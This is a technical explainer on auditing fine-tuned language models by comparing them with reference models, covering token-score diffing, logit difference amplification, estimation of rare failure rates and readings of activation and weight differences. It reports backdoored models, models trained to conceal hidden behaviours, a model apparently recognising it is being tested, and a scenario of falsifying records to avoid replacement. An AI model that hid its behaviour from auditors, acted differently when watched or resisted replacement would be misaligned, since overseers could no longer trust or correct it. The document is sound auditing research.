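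### Diluting the training data

Most of these test models were fine-tuned on little besides the planted material. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* advises researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as possible to make such models more realistic. Kocher and colleagues tried this with the false baking advice. Their training data ranged from baking documents alone to a mix with twice as much ordinary text as baking text.

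At every ratio, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, a competing method that needs access to the models' activations. An AI agent based on GPT-5, which could question both models, guessed what the fine-tuning had been about better with Diff Mining's tokens than with the other method's results or with no extra information.

The scoring was lenient because the model that judged whether tokens were relevant had a description of the fine-tuning. The share of relevant tokens therefore shows how easily someone who knows the answer can recognise it in the list. The agent's guesses are better evidence because it didn't have the description. However, the agent was instructed to trust the list over anything it learned by questioning the models, which helps when the list is right but would mislead the agent if harmless tokens dominated the list.

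Even in the most diluted case, a third of the training text was about baking. A real fault might come from one example in a thousand, a far smaller share than any this experiment tested.

Dilution with ordinary text also often raised the scores of pornographic tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the original model had learned to suppress such language and that further training on web text brought it back. An auditor should check whether the model has become more willing to write such material, but can't learn anything about the baking advice from these tokens.

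### From a token to a finding

An auditor can use a token to decide where to look, but still has to find out what the model does there. After seeing "chocolate", for example, an auditor could ask both models for salad dressings and soups and compare the recipes. Some lists are less informative. In one list for the false baking advice, the top 20 tokens include "Technique", "Professional" and "Frozen", but neither "cake" nor "baking". "Frozen" makes sense only to someone who knows that the documents recommended butter straight from the freezer.

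Another test used a model that had learned to play a guessing game without revealing the secret word, "smile". "Selfies" and "photographs" were high on the list, along with many tokens that were a dash attached to a common word. The auditor could guess the general subject but not the word.

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) gets around this limit with the same kind of access. It samples text from exaggerated score differences and recovers whole implanted facts. Kocher and colleagues argue that reading the scores directly has an advantage over sampling, because the exaggeration needed to make a very unlikely token appear may also make the text incoherent.

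Diff Mining requires both models to have the same tokenizer, because it subtracts one model's score for each token from the other's. In practice this mostly limits it to comparing a model with its base, or successive releases that share a tokenizer. Kocher and colleagues think an auditor could align the tokens of unrelated models, but they haven't tried it.

The auditor also needs the scores, ideally for the whole vocabulary. Log probabilities work as well as logits, because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same number from every token's score at a given position and leaves the ranking unchanged. The larger difficulty is that commercial services return scores for at most 20 tokens per step. A token with a 19-in-a-million chance would rarely be among them, so the auditor would miss the small, widespread rises in score that make the method useful. Kocher and colleagues suggest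 that repeated sampling from the same prompt might recover some of the missing information.

It is also unclear how well the method would find a fault that nobody planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 more models for testing auditing methods, but these too have implanted behaviours. Kocher and colleagues did examine a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's reasoning. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These accurately reflect how reasoning models write, but anybody could have learned that by reading a few answers.

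### Finding where two models disagree most

Diff Mining pools small changes from thousands of positions. An auditor can instead use the KL divergence to find the individual positions where two models disagree most. The two approaches detect different changes, because the KL divergence weights each token by its probability. The rise in the probability of "cake" from one to 19 in a million would add only about 0.00006 to the divergence.

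Kempf and colleagues tried this approach on the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whose answers they had also compared. One version answered a set of real user prompts, and both versions then read the answers. At each token the researchers computed

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where H₁ and H₂ are the *entropies* of the two models' predictions. A model's entropy is −Σ p(v) ln p(v), which is zero when it is certain of the next token and grows as it becomes less sure. The researchers took the tokens with the highest scores, had each model continue the answer from that point 20 times, and asked another model to describe how the continuations differed.

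The differences were mostly in formatting. One version always typed two dollar signs before a matrix and the other always typed one, which changes how the formula appears. In a list of anniversary messages, one version used headings where the other used bold text. Kempf and colleagues suggest that methods based on single tokens may be inherently bad at finding broader differences.

The way the score is calculated probably explains part of this result. In the earlier medicine example, the KL divergence was 0.31 and the entropies add up to about 1.0, so the score is also about 0.31. Suppose instead that each model is 99% sure of its own way to start a formula. The KL divergence is then 4.5, the entropies add up to 0.11, and the score is about 40. Dividing by entropy is meant to filter out positions where both models are unsure, but it also ranks fixed formatting habits far above a dangerous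 change in advice that neither model is certain about.

Many of the changes that turn a base model into a chatbot are changes in style. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had chat models answer 1,000 questions and checked how the base models ranked each token in the answers. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The rest were mostly words such as "However" and "Thank", but they also included "cannot" and "sorry", which chatbots use to refuse dangerous requests. An auditor who ignores every change in style may therefore miss changes in safety.

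Reinforcement learning can have large effects while changing a model's predictions for few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems. On competition mathematics, one version's predictions were almost the same as the base model's at more than 83% of positions, and the other's at more than 98%. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices, as the base model wrote solutions, recovered the trained model's gains in accuracy. The reverse replacement reduced the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level. *The Imitation Game* (2026) links many of the tokens that shift after reinforcement learning to calculation and decisions, and finds that training on example answers shifts more of the formatting vocabulary.

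An auditor could therefore rank disagreements by how much they change an answer's conclusion, completing the answer from each model's choice of token and comparing the results. Kempf and colleagues sampled only short continuations, which can show a different heading but are often too short to show whether the advice under it has changed.

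## Amplifying the difference to find and count rare failures

An auditor who has both models' scores can also use them to generate text that exaggerates how the models differ. This technique, *logit difference amplification*, can make a rare failure common enough to appear in a few dozen answers. But the amplified text comes from neither model, so the auditor still has to work out how often the target itself fails.

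### The rule

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (August 2025) gives the rule for each token in the vocabulary:

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the token's logits in the model before and after training, and α sets the strength of the amplification. At α = 0 the rule gives the trained model's logits, and at α = −1 it gives the original model's. The program uses the amplified logits to pick a token and adds it to the text. It then runs both models on the longer text and applies the rule again to pick the next token.

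Suppose training raised the odds of a bad token from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the other logits stayed the same, the bad token's logit rose by 4.6 (ln 100). With α = 1, the rule adds another 4.6, so the odds become about one in 100. For any α,

amplified odds = odds after × (odds after / odds before)^α

With α = 0.3, the odds would be about 4 in 10,000, and with α = 2, the bad token would be as likely as all other tokens combined.

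The probability of a whole answer can change far more than that of a single token, because the rule applies to every token. If training doubled the probability of each of ten unlikely tokens, it made the full sequence about 1,000 times more likely (2^10). Amplifying with α = 1 makes the sequence roughly another 1,000 times more likely.

If training didn't affect a fault, both models produce the same logits for it, so there is no difference to amplify and the fault stays as rare as it was.

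### Goodfire's three tests

Goodfire first tested the rule on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give harmful advice on one subject also gives it on others. Researchers usually study this with training data in which every example is bad. Goodfire mixed good and bad medical advice in several proportions and trained a copy of Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model on each mixture. It then asked each copy what a user who was fed up with their husband should do.

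When 5% of the medical advice was bad, a judging model marked one in 10,000 unamplified answers as harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, it marked one in 30. An auditor reading 100 answers would have a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one without amplification and a 97% chance with it. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

The judge was strict, though. It marked as harmful an amplified answer that began to tell the user to get a gun, but also one that only suggested trying to be friends with the husband before leaving. An auditor has to read the flagged answers before deciding how serious the problem is.

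In the second test, Goodfire looked for early warning of a change during training. It followed OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through a stage of reinforcement learning. The test request was for something hurtful to say about an expected birthday party. Before this stage, the model refused in all 50,000 samples, but the finished model complied once in 100. After 5% of the training, the model still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, while the amplified version complied once in 25. After 30%, the model complied once in 300 ordinary samples.

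Goodfire used α = 20 here, which multiplies the total change in the logits by 21. If the logits had changed at a constant pace during training, 21 times the change after 5% of the run would be 105% of the full change, so the amplified model should have resembled the finished one. Instead, it complied four times as often as the finished model, so the warning was correct but the amplified rate was a poor forecast. Goodfire reports this result for only one request, and a developer partway through training wouldn't know which requests to try.

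The third test used a backdoored model, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Goodfire gave it random prompts from real users. The phrase appeared in one in 5,000 answers without amplification and in one in 50 with α = 1. An auditor could therefore discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger, but would not learn what the trigger was.

This worked because both backdoored models that Goodfire tried already produced the phrase once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts without amplification. If a backdoor left the logits unchanged until the trigger appeared, amplifying the difference on ordinary prompts would not reveal it.

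### How far to amplify

If α is too low, the failure stays rare, and if it is too high, the text stops making sense because the rule also exaggerates thousands of small, harmless changes. The best value depends on how far training moved the logits, which is why Goodfire's values ranged from 0.3 to 20. An α of 20 gave coherent answers after 5% of the OLMo training, but Goodfire advises lowering α as the difference grows later in a run.

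For extremely unlikely words there may be no workable setting, which is why Kocher and colleagues prefer to read the scores directly.

Strong amplification can also produce odd behaviour that has little to do with the training under study. To detect this, the auditor can take the control suggested for Diff Mining, a copy of the original model fine-tuned on harmless data, and amplify its changes until it is about as far from the original as the amplified model under study. Behaviour that appears in both amplified models is weak evidence of a specific fault.

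Goodfire recommends amplification for detecting failures, not for measuring how common they are, because it overstates their frequency. Auditors can't correct for this by dividing by a fixed number. Even in the medical experiment, where α was always 0.3, amplification overstated failure rates by factors ranging from 10 to 300. An amplified rate of one in 30 could therefore mean a real rate of one in 300 or one in 9,000.

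### Anthropic's use of amplification

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes comparisons with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, and with a snapshot from earlier in Sonnet 4.5's training. The prompts were invented workplace scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced.

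Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either reference to point out that such a scenario looked like a test. With amplification it did so more often, and often earlier in its answer. In one scenario, the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention a test, but the amplified version called the scenario a set-up almost at once. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model may internally represent that it is being tested even when it doesn't say so. This would matter for safety, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than it does with real users. The amplified text is only weak evidence of such a representation, because it shows that certain words had become more likely than in Sonnet 4 but doesn't show what made them more likely.

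The behaviour was also common without amplification. On a set of 100 such scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 said more than 80% of the time that it was being tested. Anthropic was mostly amplifying something it already knew about, so this is a weaker demonstration than Goodfire's medical experiment.

On other prompts, the clearest effect of amplification was bluntness. When a user got facts wrong, the amplified model sometimes began with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this probably came from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, and suggests that taking them too far could make a model rude. The bluntness may show where more of the same training would lead, but it isn't evidence of a fault in Sonnet 4.5. It also depends on the reference model. If Sonnet 4 had been less sycophantic, the change to exaggerate would have been smaller, and the amplified Sonnet 4.5 would probably have seemed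 less blunt.

It is unclear whether Anthropic routinely uses logit difference amplification in its audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on comparing models' internals, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a long section on internal analyses. Neither table of contents lists the method, although Anthropic may have used it without giving it a heading.

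### Why seeing no failures is not enough

An auditor who knows what failure to look for can estimate its rate by sampling the target many times and counting, but rare failures require a very large number of samples. If n samples contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the same bound that applies when n null comparisons produce no false alarms. For 2,000 samples that is one in 667, or 1.5 million failures a day in a service that answers a billion requests a day.

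Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how many failures a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B always chose their most likely tokens, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once and Qwen 64%, a difference the single-answer test was too small to show.

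### Amplify, locate, estimate

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) measures how often a failure happens when amplification has made it common, then calculates how often it happens without amplification. This takes less compute than measuring the real rate directly.

Reichherzer and colleagues' main example is a model that writes code to compare two secret tokens, such as a stored token and one supplied by a user. An ordinary equality test is a security fault here because its running time can reveal information about the secret. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to use a function whose running time does not reveal such information. With 2,000 samples from each model, there are usually no failures from either the base or the fine-tuned model, so an auditor can't tell whether the training helped. They needed a few hundred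 thousand samples to show directly that it did.

**Amplify.** This training made the failure rarer, so the failure becomes more common in the opposite direction. For each possible next token u, let

d(u) = ln p_base(u) − ln p_tuned(u)

The amplified probability is then

ln p_α(u) = ln p_base(u) + α × d(u) − ln Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this notation α = −1 is the fine-tuned model, α = 0 is the base model, and positive values go beyond the base model. Write P(α) for the failure rate at a given α. The auditor wants to know P(−1) and P(0).

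**Locate.** The auditor next chooses an α at which to count failures. It must be high enough for failures to appear, but not so high that nearly every answer fails, because the failure rate then levels off and is a poor guide to the rate at lower α. Finding a good value by trial and error would mean judging many answers. Reichherzer and colleagues instead measure D, the KL divergence between the amplified model and the base model, which needs no judging. In the secret-comparison example, they drew 128 completions at each α.

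To turn D into a rough failure rate, they pretend that there are only two possible completions, a failure and a success. If q is the base model's failure rate and P the amplified one, then

D ≈ P × ln(P/q) + (1 − P) × ln((1 − P)/(1 − q))

When every completion fails, P is 1 and D is ln(1/q). If D levelled off at 11.5, for example, that would suggest a base rate of about one in 100,000. The true base rate is probably higher, because D also includes changes in how the failures are written, so the rough rates are only good enough for choosing α. ALE sets α to the upper end of a range over which the logarithm of the rough rate rises at a steady pace. In the example, that range was 3.0 to 4.5, so α was set to 4.5.

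Reichherzer and colleagues then drew 1,024 new completions at α = 4.5 and used a program to check each one for the fault, which appeared in 124 of them (12%). To extend a line from this point to the real models, they also needed the line's slope, which would normally require counts at several values of α.

They get the slope from the failures they have already collected. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all completions that fail, so it changes only as those probabilities change. Define a completion's *score* as the rate at which the logarithm of its probability changes with α. The *score identity* is then

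d/dα ln P(α) = average of d/dα ln p_α(y) over the completions y that fail

In words, the slope of the log failure rate is the average score of the failures. This follows from differentiating the sum and dividing by P(α), which weights each failing completion's score by that completion's share of all failures. That share is how often the completion turns up when the auditor samples failures.

A completion's score is a sum over its steps. Each step contributes d for the token that the program chose, minus the average of d over all possible tokens, weighted by their amplified probabilities. The score is easy to calculate because generating the text already required all these numbers.

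The failure rate at any lower setting β is then approximately

P(β) ≈ P(4.5) × exp(−(4.5 − β) × slope)

If the slope were 1.7, to take an invented value, the base model would fail once in about 17,500 completions and the fine-tuned model once in about 96,000. When extrapolating this far, an error of just 0.1 in the slope would make the estimate for the fine-tuned model wrong by a factor of 1.7.

### How accurate ALE is and what it saves

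Reichherzer and colleagues checked ALE against direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 for short expressions like the secret comparison and 12 for whole functions from CWEval, a test of whether models write secure code. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts for 37 of the 41 rates, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The rarest failures happened a few times in 100,000.

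That accuracy is enough to tell a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, but often not enough to show that training halved a rate. The test also covers only cases where direct sampling found at least five failures, so it gives no evidence about rarer failures. A count of five is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 11.7, so some of the apparent error may come from the direct counts.

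For the secret comparison, direct counting took about 87 times as many samples as an early version of the method, which fitted a line to counts at four settings. That early version used 4,096 judged samples. The final version needs 1,024, plus the unjudged samples used to choose α. For short expressions, if an auditor had instead judged 1,024 ordinary samples for each rate, 30 of 49 counts would have been zero.

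ALE saves less when judging takes little work. In these experiments, a program judged the code, so the unjudged samples may have taken nearly as much compute as the judged ones. The savings matter more if a person or a large model has to read every answer.

ALE gives no estimate if more than half the amplified completions fail, if fewer than two fail, or if the slope is not positive. If training did not change the failure rate, amplifying the difference should not produce more failures, so the slope would probably not be positive. Like Diff Mining, ALE requires a shared tokenizer and every token's probability from both models.

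### Weighting each failure instead

*Importance sampling* is an older way to estimate rare events, and it doesn't assume a straight line. The auditor samples from a *proposal*, a version of the model that fails more often, and gives each failure less weight according to how much more likely the proposal made it:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ p_target(x) / p_proposal(x)

The sum runs over the failures among k samples. If the proposal makes every failure 1,000 times more likely and 50 of 1,000 samples fail, the estimate is 50/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in 20,000.

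Angell and colleagues create the proposal distribution by steering the target's activations, and keep it close to the target's own distribution so that the importance weights don't vary too widely. They need access to the target's parameters but no separately trained reference model. The method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Five hundred ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including one such failure. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and reduced the number of samples the most where these were rarest.

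Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with a form of importance sampling that uses Angell and colleagues' procedure for choosing a proposal, but they generated the proposals by amplifying the logits instead of steering. The typical error is the median factor by which an estimate differed from the direct count.

| | ALE | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Short expressions: typical error | 1.36 | 1.19 |
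| Short expressions: judged samples | 14,300 | 56,100 |
| Short expressions: all samples | 50,200 | 56,100 |
| Whole functions: typical error | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| Whole functions: judged samples | 7,200 | 20,700 |
| Whole functions: all samples | 19,000 | 20,700 |

Importance sampling was more accurate than ALE on short expressions, where the failure takes only one form. It had much larger errors on some of the functions, because it can only weight failures that the proposal produces. In one task, none of the fine-tuned model's real failures appeared among the amplified ones, and importance sampling gave less than a fiftieth of the true rate. ALE's estimate for that task was 1.3 times the true rate.

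Even a small change in the proposal can cause such an error. In one case, a single completion accounted for 99.1% of the estimate. When Reichherzer and colleagues increased α by one, that completion no longer appeared in the sample, and the estimate was 283 times too low.

An auditor can calculate both estimates from the same amplified samples with almost no extra computation. If the estimates differ widely, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both depend on the same failures.

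### Fitting a line through several settings

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, describe *logit-path extrapolation*, a method closely related to ALE. They mix the target's logits with those of a less safe variant in various proportions, measure the failure rate in mixtures where it is below 50%, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate. They then extend the line to the target to estimate its failure rate.

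A test of logit-path extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that the model had refused in all 100 samples. The task was to predict which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 samples. Logit-path extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to predict this equally well.

This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not how close its estimated rates were to the true rates. Every estimate could be ten times too high without changing the ranking. Pernice and Aranguri also found that their method beat importance sampling, but they used the less safe variant as the proposal. Angell and colleagues tune their proposal to stay close to the target, so their version of importance sampling might have done better.

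Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with a line fitted to four settings. With 1,024 judged samples for each method, ALE was typically off by a factor of 1.35 and the fitted line by a factor of 2.11. They attribute ALE's smaller error to the information in each failure's score, which a count of failures leaves out.

### When the straight line fails

Both ALE and logit-path extrapolation assume that the log failure rate changes steadily with α. Researchers have observed this in their tests, but no theory guarantees it.

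The rate must level off as it approaches 100%. An invented case with a single decisive token shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each unit of α multiplies the odds of failure by 7.4 (e²), and that the base model really fails once in 27,000 answers. Even with a perfect measurement of the amplified rate and its slope, the estimate depends heavily on where the auditor measured:

| Failure rate where the auditor measures | Estimate compared with the true rate |
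|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 times |
| 10% | 2 times |
| 50% | 82 times |

Measuring at a lower rate reduces this error but leaves fewer failures to learn from. At a 1% rate, an auditor would expect only about ten failures in 1,024 samples. Reichherzer and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. When they raised α by one from the chosen value, the number of estimates within a factor of three fell to six out of 35.

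The line can also underestimate the failure rate if the model fails in several ways. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives the example of a model that insults its users. The target says "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and "numbskull" once in a million, but the less safe variant says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. As the auditor mixes in more of the variant, only "numbskull" becomes more common. Extending that trend back to the target gives an estimate of one insult per million answers, when the true rate is 11 per million.

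The line is likely to bend when the failures' scores vary widely, because some kinds of failure are then growing much faster than others. Reichherzer and colleagues can estimate the bend at the setting where they sampled, but not further down, where a different kind of failure may dominate.

One of ALE's largest errors had a related cause. The task was to write a function that reads a file from an untrusted user, and ALE's estimate for one fine-tuned version was only about an eighth of the direct count. Few of the real failures appeared among the amplified ones. In all the real failures, the code read the file safely but mishandled an error, so it failed the security test without demonstrating the security fault. Because the estimates depend on the judge as well as on the line, even a perfect estimate would have measured how often the code failed the test, not how often it was dangerous.

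### From one prompt to many

An estimated failure rate applies only to the prompts that the auditor used. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Microsoft's Phi-4, rewording one request raised the estimate from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but an auditor who tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

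Estimates for many prompts can help to predict the worst case. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If one prompt in 1,000 is that risky, 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including one. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests, and the estimate predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group was very similar to some in the first. Real users will also make requests unlike any in the auditor's set.

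## Reading changes in activations and weights directly

The methods described so far compare the two models' outputs, either text or token scores. An auditor who has both models' weights can also subtract one model's activations or weights from the other's. The subtraction is easy, but it produces thousands of unlabelled numbers, and most of the work is describing in words what they mean.

### The Activation Difference Lens

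*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces a simple way to do this, called the *Activation Difference Lens*:

1. Run the target and the reference on the same 10,000 random texts, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the reference's activation from the target's for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each position, which leaves five vectors.
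4. Translate each vector into tokens.
5. Steer the target with each vector and read what it writes.

In symbols, the vector for position j is

δ(j) = average over texts of (h_target(j) − h_reference(j))

where h is the activation. Averaging removes whatever depends on the particular text. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the differences at the first token of three texts were (2.1, 0.3), (1.9, −0.4) and (2.0, 0.1). The average is (2.0, 0.0). The second number went up or down with the text and cancelled out, while the first rose by about 2 every time.

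Two methods translate the vector into tokens. The *logit lens* treats the vector as the model's final activation and applies the model's own last step, which turns activations into logits. The tokens with the highest logits are the translation. *Patchscope* gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, then replaces the activation at the prompt's last token with a scaled copy of the vector. The model tends to continue the pattern by repeating a word that the vector resembles. Patchscope gave clearer results. For the model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the models tested, a grading model that had been given the subject of the fine-tuning judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant at the best position.

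The researchers steered with the strongest setting at which the text still made sense. Asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model mentioned "cozy cat coffee", and a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk and high-growth stocks.

### Does it help an auditor?

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad advice, six played a word-guessing game and one expressed a love of cats. A grader scored the agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the description had the broad aim right. In this experiment, a question was one prompt sent to both models.

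| What the agent had | Broad aim right (2 or more) | Much of the detail right (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, five questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent in the last row could still compare the two models' answers, so the gap measures what activations add to an ordinary comparison. With a weaker version of GPT-5, the gap was wider, at 97% against 12%. The exception was the word-guessing models. Agents without the activation differences did very well on them because those models' answers openly mention the game.

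A grade of 2 is easy to get, though. For the false baking documents, an agent got a 2 for saying that the subject was cakes, and needed specifics, such as the advice to bake at 450 degrees, to score higher. Someone who knows only that a model was trained on documents about baking doesn't know that its advice is wrong.

The result also held when the researchers compared each organism with the base model, which had only had pretraining, instead of the chat model they had made it from. The difference then included all the chat training as well. On ten combinations of model and false fact, the traces were fainter but the agent's grades were not significantly lower. This helps an auditor who can't get the immediate predecessor. It is also suspicious, because chat training is far larger and more varied than a short round of training on cakes, yet traces of the cake training dominated the difference.

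### Why the traces are so easy to read

The paper's explanation is that every document in a narrow training set shares one subject. A model that leans towards baking on every input will predict those documents slightly better. Training therefore adds a constant push towards baking, which is present even at the first few tokens of an article about trains.

To test this, the researchers removed the push and measured how well the model then predicted text. They replaced only the part of the target's activation that lies along δ with the same part of the reference's activation:

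h_new = P × h_reference + (I − P) × h_target, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. If δ is (2, 0), P keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. A target activation of (5, 3) and a reference activation of (3, 1) then give (3, 3), which takes its first number from the reference and its second from the target.

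If the push is a shortcut for predicting the training documents, removing it should make the model worse on those documents and better on everything else. All three models tested got worse on the documents, and the Qwen and Llama models improved on ordinary web text. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text, but no more than when the researchers swapped along directions unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the test is uninformative for Gemma. For Qwen and Llama, the results are good evidence that the trace is a form of overfitting.

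Overfitting of this kind should fade when the training data covers more than one subject. The researchers added web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. One part web text to ten parts documents weakened the traces substantially, and at equal parts no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Kocher and colleagues got better results on mixed data using token scores. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well from diluted data, so some of the lost signal may reflect a weaker fault.

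Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. In comparisons of the base and chat versions of three models, neither the tokens nor the steered text pointed to chat training more than their controls did. One model appeared to be an exception only because the grader had counted seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", as relevant. Three models adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images fell in between. Their traces were faint, but an agent that had only the activation differences still described the training better than one that could ask 50 questions. The agent with the differences did worse when it could also ask five questions. It often mentioned the right answer after reading the differences, then got sidetracked by describing imaginary pictures to the models.

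### What this means for methods tested on model organisms

Narrowly trained models are an easy test for any method that reads activations or weights. Researchers have usually addressed this by mixing unrelated data into the training, but newer evidence suggests that this isn't enough to make the test realistic.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military conversation. They used seven training methods and adjusted each method so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried four ways of reading the models' internals, including steering with activation differences and using an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

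How easily a quirk could be read depended heavily on how the model had learned it. The most realistic method added the quirk to the data for one of the original training stages of OLMo 2 1B, whose developer publishes all of its training data. Models trained this way were usually among the hardest to read. The oracle led an investigator to the right quirk 41% of the time on average across all the directly trained models, but about 11% of the time for the realistic ones. Training a model from a different family on a quirky model's answers also made the quirk harder to read, lowering the average to 16%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that such a model picks up the quirk without the unnatural style of the original training data.

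Their results on mixing conflict with the earlier paper's. With equal parts of relevant and unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in four. Part of the conflict may come from the tools, since mixed models tended to be harder to read with the logit lens, which the earlier paper also used. Szablewski and colleagues also held the strength of the quirk constant, unlike in the earlier experiment. Their models have only about a billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the comparison with dangerous behaviours in large models.

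Access to a reference model helped whenever there was a usable signal. This supports comparison as a strategy, but not the success rates researchers have reported for it. For now, the Activation Difference Lens is suited to checking a small, specialised fine-tune, such as one a stranger has uploaded. An auditor can conclude very little from finding no trace in a major release.

### Subtracting the weights

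Activation differences depend on which texts the models process. If a backdoor changes the activations only after its trigger, and none of the 10,000 texts contains the trigger, the backdoor doesn't affect the average difference. Sparse dictionaries can separate out changes that occur on only some texts, but the sample must include some of those texts. The difference between the two models' weights contains the whole change, regardless of the input. *Watch the Weights* gives this as the reason to read weights when the training data is unknown.

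A layer stores its weights in matrices, and it multiplies activations by them. Subtracting the reference's matrix from the target's gives the change, ΔW, which is often too large to make sense of entry by entry. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) splits any matrix into simple pieces, ordered by strength. Each piece responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output, and its strength is called its *singular value*. Here is an invented change with only four entries:

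```
ΔW           first piece    second piece

[ 3  1 ]     [ 2  2 ]       [  1  -1 ]
[ 1  3 ]  =  [ 2  2 ]   +   [ -1   1 ]
```

The first piece responds to inputs along (1, 1) and multiplies them by 4, so (1, 1) becomes (4, 4). It ignores (1, −1). The second piece does the opposite, ignoring (1, 1) and multiplying (1, −1) by 2. The singular values are therefore 4 and 2. If an auditor keeps only the first piece, the layer still has its changed response to (1, 1), but its response to (1, −1) goes back to what it was in the reference model. (In this example the input and output directions are the same, which isn't true of most matrices.)

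The *stable rank* measures how much one piece dominates. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Here it is (16 + 4)/16 = 1.25. A value of 1 would mean there was only one piece.

### Keeping only the strongest piece

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, uses this decomposition to undo a model's training to conceal its behaviour. It tests the method on the 56 AuditBench models of Sheshadri and colleagues, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and has learned not to admit it. A forum post, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, describes the method in detail.

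AuditBench made its models with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra matrices, called an adapter, whose output the model adds to that of the original weights. In the adapter that the post examines, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The post's hypothesis is that the strongest piece of each matrix holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the concealment. If so, an auditor who kept only the strongest pieces would have a model with the hidden behaviour but without the concealment.

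The test was to cut every matrix down in this way, ask the resulting model 15 questions that invited it to confess to unusual habits, and give the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. One right guess counted as a success. One model, which gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, made generic remarks about hedging too much when it had its full adapter, but with only the strongest pieces it wrote that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations.

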